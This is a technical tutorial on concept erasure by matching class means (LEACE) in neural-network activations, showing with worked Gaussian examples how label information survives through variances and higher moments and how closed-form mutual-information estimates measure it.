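# Gaussian estimates of the label information left after class means are matched

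## What does matching class means do to a representation?

Concept erasure edits a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes from an input, so that a chosen fact about the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes, becomes hard or impossible to recover from them. Researchers use it for fairness, to hide a protected attribute from later classifiers, and for interpretability, to see how the network's behaviour changes without the concept. Mean matching, the form of erasure that takes the least compute and has the simplest theory, gives the activations the same average for every value of the concept.

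An *activation*, or representation, is the vector X of d numbers that a network computes for an input at a chosen layer. In the base version of the language model BERT, d is 768. The *label* Z is the concept class, one of K values with probabilities p₁ to p_K. For example, the label could be "male" or "female" for a biography, or one of 18 part-of-speech tags for a word. A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict Z from X, usually logistic regression for a linear probe and a small neural network for a nonlinear one. *Leakage* is the probe's accuracy on held-out data minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, so 70% accuracy on a balanced two-class set is a leakage of 20 percentage points (pp).

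The *class mean* μ_k is the average activation among inputs with label k. The *class covariance* Σ_k is the d × d matrix with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of coordinates off it. For an example small enough to work by hand, take two equally likely classes, A and B, both Gaussian in the plane with independent coordinates:

| | Class A | Class B |
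|---|---|---|
| Coordinate one | mean +1, variance 1 | mean −1, variance 1 |
| Coordinate two | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 9 |

The covariances of classes A and B are Σ_A = diag(1, 1) and Σ_B = diag(1, 9), where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The *pooled within-class covariance* Σ_W is their average, diag(1, 5). The *total covariance* Σ adds the variance of the class means to Σ_W. That variance is 1 in coordinate one and 0 in coordinate two, so Σ = diag(2, 5).

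The *label entropy* H(Z) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k measures uncertainty about the label before the activation is known. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two equally likely labels have entropy ln 2, about 0.693 nats, and a 90/10 split has 0.325. *Mutual information*, I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), is the drop in that uncertainty once X is known. Suppose the label is balanced and the only informative part of an activation is one binary coordinate that agrees with the label 90% of the time in each class. The mutual information is then 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Mutual information is zero only when X and Z are independent, and it never exceeds H(Z).

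### Equal means and useless linear predictors

The theory rests on an equivalence that Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved. Write Z as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the position of the input's class and zeros elsewhere, and let an affine predictor be any function b + Ax that turns an activation x into K scores. Provided every class has nonzero probability, the following conditions hold together or fail together:

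- Every class mean μ_k equals the overall mean μ = E[X].
- The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which holds the covariance of each coordinate of X with each entry of the one-hot Z, is zero.
- No affine predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, under any loss that is convex in the prediction.

A loss is convex when the penalty for an average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their penalties. Squared error and cross-entropy (the loss that logistic regression minimizes) are both convex. Belrose and colleagues call a representation *linearly guarded* when it meets these conditions. Another equivalent condition they give is that every affine score has the same average in every class.

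The k-th entry of Z is 1 with probability p_k and 0 otherwise, so its covariance with coordinate i of X is p_k times the difference between the class mean and the overall mean in that coordinate. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two means are equal. For class A in the two-dimensional example, the covariance is ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5 for coordinate one and 0 for coordinate two.

If every class has the same mean, no affine predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant predictor when the loss is convex. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class k, the average loss of b + AX is therefore at least the loss at the average prediction, b + Aμ_k, where μ_k is the class mean. If all the μ_k equal μ, this average prediction is b + Aμ for every class, so the affine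 predictor does no better than a constant predictor that always outputs b + Aμ.

The converse needs only the cross-entropy loss. The best constant predictor has zero weights and gives class k the score ln p_k. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights that feed score k is p_k(μ − μ_k), which is nonzero whenever the class mean μ_k differs from the overall mean μ. A small step against a nonzero gradient lowers the loss, so the constant predictor can be optimal among linear predictors only if all the class means are equal.

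### The LEACE map

Many edits satisfy the theorem. Replacing every activation with zero does, and it destroys everything else too. Belrose and colleagues looked for the affine edit that matches the means at the smallest expected squared change to the activations, and found it in closed form. They named it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W is the whitening matrix, Σ^(−1/2) when Σ is invertible, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse (in that case simply Σ^(1/2)), and P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. Reading the formula from the right:

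1. Subtract the overall mean and multiply by W. In these whitened coordinates every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies in directions correlated with the label. The columns of Σ_XZ add up to zero, since the entries of a one-hot vector always add up to 1, so there are at most K − 1 such directions.
3. Multiply by W⁺ to undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original x.

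With two classes the algebra collapses. Let δ = μ_A − μ_B. The edit slides each point along δ by a distance that depends on a single linear score:

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

In the example, δ = (2, 0), μ = (0, 0) and Σ⁻¹ = diag(1/2, 1/5). The numerator is then x₁ and the denominator is 2, so the edit subtracts (x₁, 0). LEACE therefore maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), moving points by a mean squared distance of 2. Before the edit, a rule that guesses class A whenever the first coordinate is positive is right 84% of the time. After the edit, that coordinate is always 0, both class means are at the origin, and the classes differ only in the second coordinate, where one class has nine times the variance of the other.

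Because the coordinates in this example are uncorrelated, whitening has no real effect and the edit is an ordinary deletion. Whitening matters when the coordinates are correlated. Belrose and colleagues give a case with a first feature X₁ and a label Z that are independent, each equal to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a second feature X₂ = X₁ + Z. Deleting X₂ removes the label with an expected squared change of 2. LEACE instead uses X₁ to predict part of X₂ and replaces X₂ with X₁, which reduces the expected squared change to 1. Geometrically, this is an oblique projection. It flattens the space along the direction that separates the class means, as any valid affine edit must, and chooses where the points land so as to move them least. The same edit is also the smallest under any other inner product on the activation space, not only under ordinary Euclidean distance. Fitting the map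 requires labels, but applying it to new activations does not. An eraser that sees each input's label can make a still smaller edit.

### What it costs a real network

Matching class means changes very few dimensions of a representation. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations, the rank fell by 17, one less than the number of classes (K − 1). An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats. After 20 rounds, INLP had cut the rank by 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

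The same group then applied LEACE to the input of every layer of several language models and measured the damage in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, erasing part of speech raised the figure from 0.69 to 1.73. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69, so the model does use the part-of-speech information in its means. Spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal projection that also matches the class means, raised the figure to 3.24. Both edits satisfy the same theorem, so the gap between them measures damage unrelated to the concept. LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen vectors, and in these runs the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. The group fixed this by blending in just enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from rising. The guarantee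 still holds because any weighted average of two mean-matching matrices also matches the means.

After the edit, logistic regression predicted gender from BERT encodings of biographies no better than chance. The accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between its true positive rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting that classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158.

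That rebound seems to conflict with the theorem about useless linear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason, though it studied images, not biographies. Sensitive groups with equal means over a whole population can still have different means among nurses or among surgeons. The paper proves that when a binary task label and a binary sensitive label are associated, an edit cannot equalize the sensitive groups' means both overall and within each task class without also erasing the linear signal for the task. This is because, if the groups have equal means within each task class, each group's overall mean is a weighted average of the same two task-class means. The weights differ between the groups, so the overall means are equal only if the two task-class means are equal.

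LEACE dates from 2023, and in 2026 it is still the usual first step or the reference eraser. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) introduces a nonlinear eraser that repeatedly trains a neural-network probe and moves each activation against the probe's gradient, within the region where natural activations lie. Its two stronger variants run LEACE before this loop, and one of them also removes the two leading directions in which the class covariances differ. For embeddings of faces and chest radiographs, He and colleagues use LEACE as their main population-wide eraser. *LIBERTy*, a 2026 benchmark of explanations for language models, treats LEACE as the state of the art in erasure but uses it only on a disease-detection dataset, on the ground that "erasing" a symptom has a clear meaning (its absence) while erasing an occupation does not.

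### The limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only affine predictors. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends it to polynomial predictors of degree N, which cannot beat a constant predictor under convex losses if the classes agree in all their moments up to order N. Mean matching is the case N = 1. Careful users therefore also report a nonlinear probe. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), an audit of networks trained on brain recordings, does so after using LEACE to erase the identity of the person recorded.

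The restriction to convex losses also matters, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a single coordinate equals −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1 in class A, and has the mirror image of that distribution in class B. Both means are zero, so the theorem applies, but the linear rule "guess B if the value is positive" is right 90% of the time. Similarly, He and colleagues note that a linear score can still be useful for ranking inputs when the class means are equal. Standard training does not find such rules. Logistic regression minimizes a strictly convex loss, so its best fit to mean-matched data is a constant score, which has zero leakage on that data.

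LEACE estimates Σ and Σ_XZ from a sample, and the class means match exactly only on that sample. On new inputs they differ by sampling error, so a linear probe's held-out accuracy can be slightly off chance.

The largest gap is between linear guardedness and independence. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, state the difference with V-information, a version of mutual information that counts only what a chosen family V of predictors can extract:

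I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X)

Here H_V(Z|X) is the lowest cross-entropy any member of V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it achieves without seeing X. If V is the family of log-linear predictors (affine scores that a softmax turns into probabilities), mean matching makes the difference H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X) exactly zero, but I(X;Z) can remain positive. For example, suppose four tight, equally heavy clusters are placed symmetrically in the four quadrants of the plane, and opposite quadrants share a label. Both class means fall at the origin, so no affine predictor beats a constant, but the quadrant determines the label and I(X;Z) is ln 2. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a linear classifier can expose such information. A four-class softmax classifier on these activations can output the quadrant, and anyone who sees its predictions can infer the label that the edit was supposed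 to hide.

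## What can still reveal the label when the class means are equal?

In the two-dimensional example, only the second coordinate, x, still has a different distribution in each class after LEACE. Its mean is 0 in both classes, but its variance is 1 in class A and 9 in class B. Because the means are equal, any rule for guessing the label has to use the shapes of the two distributions.

### Same centre, different spread

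When the classes are equally likely, the most accurate classifier picks the class with the higher density at x. Both classes are Gaussian. The density of class A is proportional to exp(−x²/2) and that of class B to ⅓ exp(−x²/18), so class B has the higher density when

(4/9)x² > ln 3, that is, when |x| > 1.572.

An activation of class A lies inside the band from −1.572 to 1.572 with probability 88.4%. One of class B lies outside it with probability 60.0%. The classifier is therefore right 74.2% of the time, a leakage of 24.2 pp from an activation whose class means agree perfectly. (The next section works out how much information this is in nats.)

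This rule is not linear, because it cuts the line at two points. A linear classifier on one coordinate can cut only once, but it still beats guessing:

| Rule | Right on class A | Right on class B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guess B if x is above 1.572 | 94.2% | 30.0% | 62.1% |
| Guess B if x is above 1.572 or below −1.572 | 88.4% | 60.0% | 74.2% |

The best single threshold leaks 12.1 pp, exactly half as much as the best classifier, because it covers only one of the two tails where class B is more likely.

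Very little data is enough to exploit the difference in spread. Suppose an attacker holds one labelled example from each class and gives a new activation the label of the nearer example. *Extreme classification* is a set of proofs about this one-example setting, and *Extreme classification* (2026) includes the case of two Gaussian classes with unequal variances. At equal means its formula for the accuracy on a class with variance a, when the other class has variance b, reduces to

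½ + (1/π) arcsin[(b − a) / √((a + b)(5a + b))].

For variances 1 and 9, this gives 73.6% on class A and 37.8% on class B, or 55.7% on average. Moving the means apart can only raise that average.

### Accuracy is not a convex loss

The 62.1% in the table does not contradict the LEACE theorem, because the theorem covers only convex losses and the error rate is not convex. An activation of class B has a loss of 1 if its score is negative and 0 if its score is positive. Scores of −3 and 1 have an average loss of 0.5, but their midpoint, −1, has a loss of 1. If the loss were convex, the loss at the midpoint would be at most 0.5.

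The proof of the theorem fails where it applies Jensen's inequality to the error rate. For example, a classifier might guess B when the score x − 1.572 is positive. The score averages −1.572 within class B, so a classifier that saw only the class average would get class B wrong every time, an error rate of 1. If Jensen's inequality applied, the error rate on the individual activations of class B would also have to be at least 1. The actual rate is 0.70, because 30% of the activations are above the threshold.

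Under cross-entropy, which is convex, the same score instead does worse than a constant guess of 50%. If a logistic model treats x − 1.572 as the log-odds of class B, its expected loss is at least 0.97 nats by Jensen's inequality, against 0.693 for the constant guess. The loss is large for class B activations in the left tail. At x = −6, for example, the model assigns class B odds of about 1 in 1,900 and loses 7.6 nats. Shrinking the weights reduces the expected loss, and the best weight is zero.

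Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define a second kind of guardedness in terms of accuracy. They illustrate the need for it with a classifier on balanced data that always gives the correct label a probability of ½ + Δ. It is right every time, yet its cross-entropy approaches ln 2 as Δ shrinks. The illustration is weaker than it seems, because multiplying the weights of such a linear classifier by a large constant would drive its loss to zero, and training a good probe would find those larger weights. The variance example is stronger, because no rescaling of a linear score helps there.

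They also prove a bound that makes the accuracy version useful. If the two labels are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, then the output rates of any binary linear classifier differ between the two classes by at most 4ε, summed over the two outputs. In the variance example, the best linear rule beats chance by 0.121, so the limit is 0.484. The single-threshold rule reaches this limit. It outputs "B" for 30.0% of class B and 5.8% of class A, a gap of 24.2 points on each of its two outputs. A downstream linear classifier can therefore treat the two classes quite differently even when their means match exactly.

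When the class means are equal, a linear rule can still get arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy. The skewed example in the previous section reached 90%, and *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) studies the same layout with adjustable spacing. In each class, a share ν of the points sits at distance 1 on the wrong side of zero, and the rest sit at a small distance M on the right side. A threshold at zero misclassifies only the share ν. The class means coincide when M = ν/(1 − ν), and ν can be as small as one likes. If M is any smaller, the outliers pull each class mean to the wrong side, and a linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss points the wrong way and misclassifies everything except the outliers.

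This matters in practice only if someone can find the accurate rule. In one dimension, a scan over thresholds finds it. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the most accurate linear rule is NP-hard in general, as Ben-David and colleagues note, which is why people train probes with convex losses. Those losses are a safe substitute for accuracy when the family being searched contains the best possible classifier. The best classifier for the variance example is two-sided, so it lies outside the affine family. If logistic regression also receives x² as an input, its family contains the best classifier. The fit then converges to the score (4/9)x² − ln 3, and accuracy rises to 74.2%.

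### Labels hidden in products of signs

The label is only partly recoverable in the variance example, but it is fully recoverable from either of two patterns built from signs. In both patterns, each coordinate is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability.

In the *XOR* ("exclusive or") pattern, the label is the product of two coordinates, Z = x₁x₂. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label +1, and the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label −1. This is the four-quadrant arrangement from the end of the previous section, with each cluster shrunk to a point. Both class means are (0, 0), but the covariance between the coordinates is +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, so it reveals the label.

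In *three-way parity*, the label Z = x₁x₂x₃ is the product of three coordinates, each 1 or −1. The points with label +1 are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each coordinate averages 0 over these four points, and so does each product of two coordinates. For instance, x₁x₂ takes the values 1, −1, −1 and 1. The same holds for the label −1. Both classes therefore have mean zero and identity covariance, and any two coordinates together are independent of the label, although all three determine it.

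| | XOR | Three-way parity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each coordinate | 0 in both classes | 0 in both classes |
| Average product of two different coordinates | +1 and −1 | 0 in both classes |
| Average product of all three coordinates | (only two exist) | +1 and −1 |
| Mutual information I(X;Z) | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Accuracy of the best linear rule | 75% | 75% |

The last row also shows the gap between accuracy and convex loss. For XOR, a rule that guesses +1 only if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 gets three of the four points right. For parity, a rule that guesses −1 if the three coordinates add up to a positive number, and +1 otherwise, gets six of eight right. No linear rule does better. Any linear rule gets at least one point of an XOR pattern wrong, and each of the cube's six faces contains such a pattern. Since each corner belongs to only three faces, a linear rule must get at least two corners wrong.

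When the label is the product of k signs, any product of fewer than k different coordinates has the same average in both classes. An audit that only checks products up to a fixed order can therefore miss a label that the activation fully determines.

A small nonlinearity can recover a surprising amount of label information from real activations, even though they are not sign patterns. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's encodings of biographies with RLACE, a method that trains a projection against a linear classifier, until linear models scored at most 2% above the majority rate. They then trained a softmax layer solely to reveal gender, followed by a logistic classifier whose only input was which softmax output was largest. With four to eight outputs, the two together recovered gender almost completely. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell pairs of professions apart leaked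 much less about gender through their predictions.

In an example from He and colleagues, the sensitive label and the task label are independent fair coin flips, and the representation holds only their exclusive-or (XOR). The representation is fully independent of the sensitive label, which is a stronger condition than any moment match. But anyone who also knows the task label can compute the sensitive label exactly.

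### Polynomial predictors and higher moments

The sign patterns illustrate the polynomial extension of the LEACE theorem that Quirke and Belrose proved. A *moment* of order n is the expected value of a product of n coordinates, with repeats allowed, so x₁² and x₁x₂ both give moments of order two. A *polynomial predictor* of degree N gives each class a score made of a constant plus a weighted sum of products of up to N coordinates. Their result has two directions:

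- If every class has the same moments of every order from 1 to N, no polynomial predictor of degree N achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant, under any loss convex in the prediction.
- If the best constant is optimal among polynomial predictors of degree N under cross-entropy, every class has the same moments of every order from 1 to N.

This follows from treating each product as a new coordinate. For two coordinates and N = 2, the activation (x₁, x₂) becomes the longer vector (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²). A polynomial in the old vector is an affine function of the new one, and the class moments of the old vector are the class means of the new one, so the earlier theorem applies unchanged. For BERT's 768-number activations, the quadratic version has 296,064 coordinates.

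The gradient argument for the converse carries over too. With a product m in place of a coordinate, the gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weight on m in the score for class k is

p_k (E[m] − E[m | Z = k]).

In the variance example with m = x², the average of m is 5 overall and 9 in class B. The gradient for class B is therefore ½ × (5 − 9) = −2, so giving x² a positive weight for class B lowers the loss.

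This converse also holds for some losses other than cross-entropy, but convexity alone does not guarantee it. For example, a loss that ignores the prediction is convex, but no predictor beats a constant under it, whatever the moments are. Quirke and Belrose require the loss to have bounded partial derivatives, which allows them to exchange the derivative and the expectation. They also require that raising the score of a wrong class always changes the loss, at a rate that does not depend on which other class is the right one. Cross-entropy satisfies both conditions because its derivative with respect to a wrong class's score is the probability the model assigns to that class, which is strictly between 0 and 1.

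So matching moments up to a given order limits only predictors of that degree or lower. Equal means stop affine predictors, but a quadratic predictor still succeeds on both the variance example and XOR. Equal means and covariances stop quadratic predictors (erasers that aim for this are covered later), but a cubic predictor solves three-way parity perfectly with the single term x₁x₂x₃. If activations are bounded, matching moments guarantees identical class distributions only when the moments match at every order.

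Neural-network probes are not polynomials, so no finite polynomial order bounds what they can detect. Two ReLU units, each of which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, can add up to |x|, which is enough to implement the 74.2% rule. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) selects its edits by the leakage of a linear probe with a convex loss, then tests the edited activations with a ReLU network and with separate linear probes inside each task class. Low overall linear leakage did not imply low leakage within the task classes, so the paper claims better task performance at equal linear leakage, not complete removal. On several datasets, the nonlinear probe recovered less after erasure with KRaM, a rival method, though KRaM often had lower accuracy for the worst-served group.

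### Ranking

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so auditors often prefer the *AUROC*, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counted as half. A score that carries no information about the label has an AUROC of 0.5. When the class means are equal, a linear score can still have an AUROC other than 0.5, because the AUROC compares pairs of scores rather than averaging a convex loss.

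When both classes have Gaussian scores with equal means, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever the two variances are, because the difference between two independent scores, one from each class, is Gaussian with mean zero and so is positive half the time. The AUROC is also 0.5 whenever both score distributions are symmetric about the same centre. In the variance example, x has an AUROC of 0.5 even though a threshold on x classifies 62.1% of cases correctly. The nonlinear score x² has an AUROC of 0.795.

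When the classes are skewed, the ranking of their values can still reveal the label. In the previous section's skewed example (−1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1 in class A, mirrored in class B), a member of class B outranks a member of class A exactly when neither is an outlier, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Matching the variances as well does not prevent this. Let class A be an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted down by 1, and let class B be its mirror image. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but class B outranks class A with probability 1 − 3e⁻² ≈ 0.594, and a threshold at zero classifies 63.2% of cases correctly.

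A standard audit would miss the remaining label information, because logistic regression fitted to the eraser's own data gives every example the same score and so has an AUROC of 0.5 there by construction. He and colleagues conclude that such a test provides no evidence about leakage on new data. It also provides no evidence about other linear scores on the old data. In the skewed example, the audit gives an AUROC of 0.5 for a coordinate that ranks the classes correctly 81% of the time.

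## How is label information computed from class means and covariances?

A probe's accuracy depends on which classifiers the auditor tries, as the gap between the single threshold and the two-sided rule showed. Closed-form Gaussian formulas avoid that search by estimating I(X;Z), in nats, from only the class probabilities, means and covariances.

The formulas start from a second way of writing mutual information. Knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label by exactly as much as knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the activation, so

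I(X;Z) = h(X) − Σ_k p_k h(X|Z=k).

Here h is *differential entropy*, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, the counterpart of label entropy for continuous variables. Its value depends on the units. Multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 adds ln 1000 to h(X) and to every class entropy, so the difference does not change.

A d-dimensional Gaussian with covariance Σ has the entropy

h = ½ log((2πe)^d |Σ|),

where |Σ| is the determinant, the product of the variances along the distribution's principal axes. The mean does not appear, because moving a distribution does not change its spread. In one dimension, a variance of 1 gives 1.419 nats and a variance of 9 gives 2.518 nats. The gap is ln 3, the logarithm of the ratio of the standard deviations.

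Real activations are not exactly Gaussian. Even when every class is Gaussian, the mixture of the classes usually is not. The formulas use Gaussian entropies anyway, and the next section measures the resulting error.

### One covariance for all classes

The simpler estimate gives h(X) the Gaussian entropy for the total covariance Σ, and gives every class the Gaussian entropy for the pooled within-class covariance Σ_W. The factor (2πe)^d cancels, which leaves the *mean-only estimate*:

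J1 = ½ log(|Σ| / |Σ_W|).

Write S for the covariance of the class means, so that Σ = Σ_W + S. If all the class means are equal, S is zero and so is J1. Any difference between the means makes |Σ| larger than |Σ_W| and J1 positive. With two classes and δ = μ_A − μ_B, the estimate simplifies to

J1 = ½ log(1 + p_A p_B δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ).

The quantity δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ is the squared distance between the class means, measured in units of the within-class spread. In the two-dimensional example, δ = (2, 0) and Σ_W = diag(1, 5), so the squared distance is 4 and J1 = ½ ln(1 + ¼ × 4) = ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats.

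J1 is also a sum over *canonical correlations* between the activation and the one-hot label. The largest, ρ₁, is the highest correlation possible between a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and a weighted sum of the label's entries. Each later one is the highest correlation possible between two such sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier sums. At most K − 1 of them are nonzero.

The link to J1 takes three steps:

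1. The best linear prediction of X from the one-hot label is the class mean. The prediction has covariance S, and the residual has covariance Σ_W.
2. Whitening with W = Σ^(−1/2) turns the total covariance into the identity matrix. The predicted part becomes WSW, whose eigenvalues are the squared canonical correlations ρᵢ². Each one is the share of the variance in a whitened direction that the label explains.
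3. The residual part becomes I − WSW, with eigenvalues 1 − ρᵢ². The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so |Σ_W| / |Σ| is the product of the factors 1 − ρᵢ².

Therefore

J1 = −½ Σᵢ log(1 − ρᵢ²).

In the example, the label explains half the variance of coordinate one and none of the variance of coordinate two. The only nonzero ρ² is ½, and −½ ln(1 − ½) is again 0.347.

This form also connects J1 to the LEACE map, which removes exactly the whitened directions with nonzero canonical correlations and so makes every ρᵢ zero.

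### A covariance for each class

The other estimate gives each class the Gaussian entropy for its own covariance Σ_k, and so includes differences in spread. This is the *two-moment estimate*:

J2 = ½ log|Σ| − ½ Σ_k p_k log|Σ_k|.

In the example, |Σ| = 10, |Σ_A| = 1 and |Σ_B| = 9, so J2 = ½ ln 10 − ¼ ln 9 = 0.602 nats.

J2 is also an average of *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences*. The KL divergence D(p‖q) is the expected value of log(p/q) when x is drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same distribution. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from each class's distribution to the mixture of all classes. J2 has the same form but replaces each class's distribution with a Gaussian, and the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the overall mean and covariance.

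The divergence from the Gaussian of class k to the overall Gaussian is

½ [ log(|Σ| / |Σ_k|) + tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_k) + (μ_k − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ_k − μ) − d ],

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Averaging the middle two terms over the classes gives the trace of Σ⁻¹ times the average of Σ_k + (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ. That average is the total covariance Σ, so the result is tr(Σ⁻¹Σ) = d, which cancels the −d. Only the log-determinants remain, and they add up to J2.

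In the example, the divergence is 0.751 nats for class A and 0.453 for class B, and their average is 0.602. The KL form also shows that J2 is never negative and is zero only when every class has the same mean and covariance.

### The covariance term

Adding and subtracting ½ log|Σ_W| splits the two-moment estimate into J1 and a remainder, the *covariance term*:

J2 − J1 = ½ log|Σ_W| − ½ Σ_k p_k log|Σ_k|.

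This remainder is never negative. If we shift every class so that its mean is at the origin, the class covariances stay the same, the total covariance becomes Σ_W, and J2 equals the covariance term. Since J2 is an average of KL divergences, the covariance term is at least zero, and it equals zero only if every class covariance equals Σ_W. The same inequality, log|Σ_W| ≥ Σ_k p_k log|Σ_k|, follows from the concavity of the log-determinant.

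For two equally likely classes, the covariance term breaks into one contribution per direction. An invertible change of coordinates can turn Σ_A into the identity and Σ_B into a diagonal matrix with entries λ₁ to λ_d. Each λᵢ is the variance of class B divided by the variance of class A along one direction, and the covariance term is

½ Σᵢ log[(1 + λᵢ) / (2√λᵢ)].

A ratio of 9 contributes as much as a ratio of 1/9, because swapping the classes changes nothing.

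| Variance ratio between the classes | Contribution to the covariance term (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.112 |
| 9 | 0.255 |

Small differences each contribute very little, but they add up across directions. If the ratio were 1.1 in all 768 directions of a BERT activation, the covariance term would be 0.436 nats, more than a ninefold difference in a single direction contributes. Errors in estimating the variances from a finite sample add up in the same way, so the number of samples is discussed in its own section.

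### Before and after LEACE

In the example, the two classes have the same variance in coordinate one, but their variances in coordinate two are 1 and 9. The covariance term is therefore 0.255 nats, all of it from coordinate two, while J1 comes entirely from coordinate one. LEACE deletes coordinate one. In coordinate two, the class variances are still 1 and 9, and the total and pooled variances are both 5.

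| | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Total covariance | diag(2, 5) | 5 |
| Pooled within-class covariance | diag(1, 5) | 5 |
| Mean-only estimate J1 | 0.347 | 0 |
| Covariance term | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Two-moment estimate J2 | 0.602 | 0.255 |

After any edit that matches the class means, S is zero and Σ = Σ_W, so J1 = ½ log 1 = 0, however much label information remains. J1 is zero both for the four-quadrant pattern, where the activation determines the label completely, and for an activation that is independent of the label. Getting J1 = 0 after LEACE therefore confirms only that the code ran correctly. On new data, J1 can be slightly above zero, but only because the new class means do not match exactly.

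Only the covariance term of J2 can therefore detect the label information that remains after the class means are matched, and it can miss some of that information. With three-way parity, for example, both classes have zero mean and identity covariance, so J2 is zero even though the activation determines the label.

For the surviving coordinate of the example, the covariance term J2 is 0.255 nats, somewhat higher than the I(X;Z) of 0.186 nats found by numerical integration. J2 is too high because a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian has less entropy than a single Gaussian with the same variance.

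LEACE left the covariance term unchanged here only because the classes had equal variances in the deleted coordinate. If class B had a variance of 4 in coordinate one, the covariance term would have been 0.367 before the edit, and deleting the coordinate would have reduced it by 0.112. No affine edit can increase the term, because it is an average of KL divergences, and applying the same map to two distributions never increases the divergence between them.

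The estimates stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) proves this for a family of measures built from ratios of covariance determinants. A linear map T multiplies every determinant by |T|², which cancels in the ratio.

*LEACE* proves that an affine edit matches the class means if and only if its matrix sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. LEACE and the orthogonal projection that removes the same columns both discard only those directions, so an invertible map connects their outputs. Since J2 is invariant to such maps, the two edits leave the same J2 when applied to the same activations. Their effects on a language model can still differ widely, as the LLaMA 7B runs showed, since J2 estimates only the remaining label information and does not measure other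 damage.

### Determinants after a direction has gone

The "after" column of the table uses only the variances of the surviving coordinate because the formula for J2 is undefined in the original two coordinates. There, the total covariance after LEACE is diag(0, 5) and the class covariances are diag(0, 1) and diag(0, 9). All three determinants are zero, so their logarithms are minus infinity and the formula becomes infinity minus infinity.

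The same thing happens in any dimension. In the BERT activations with 18 part-of-speech tags erased, 17 directions have no variance in any class.

Software may not report an error, because rounding usually leaves a tiny value in place of each zero. Suppose rounding leaves a variance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the total covariance and 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in each class covariance along one removed direction. This adds ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats to J2. If the same happened in all 17 directions, rounding error would add 5.9 nats to the estimate, about twice the largest possible entropy of an 18-class label (2.89 nats).

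The remedy is to compute every determinant on the subspace that survives:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of the total covariance after the edit. Keep those with eigenvalues clearly above rounding error and put them in the columns of a matrix Q. If the original covariance was invertible, there should be d − K + 1 of them, or 751 in the BERT example.
2. Replace Σ, Σ_W and every Σ_k by QᵀΣQ, QᵀΣ_WQ and QᵀΣ_kQ, using the same Q each time.
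3. Find each log-determinant from a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix whose product with its own transpose gives the covariance. The log-determinant is twice the sum of the logarithms of the factor's diagonal entries.

Calculating the determinant and then taking its logarithm can fail even when the matrix is invertible. If each of the 751 variances were 0.1, their product would be 10⁻⁷⁵¹, far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent.

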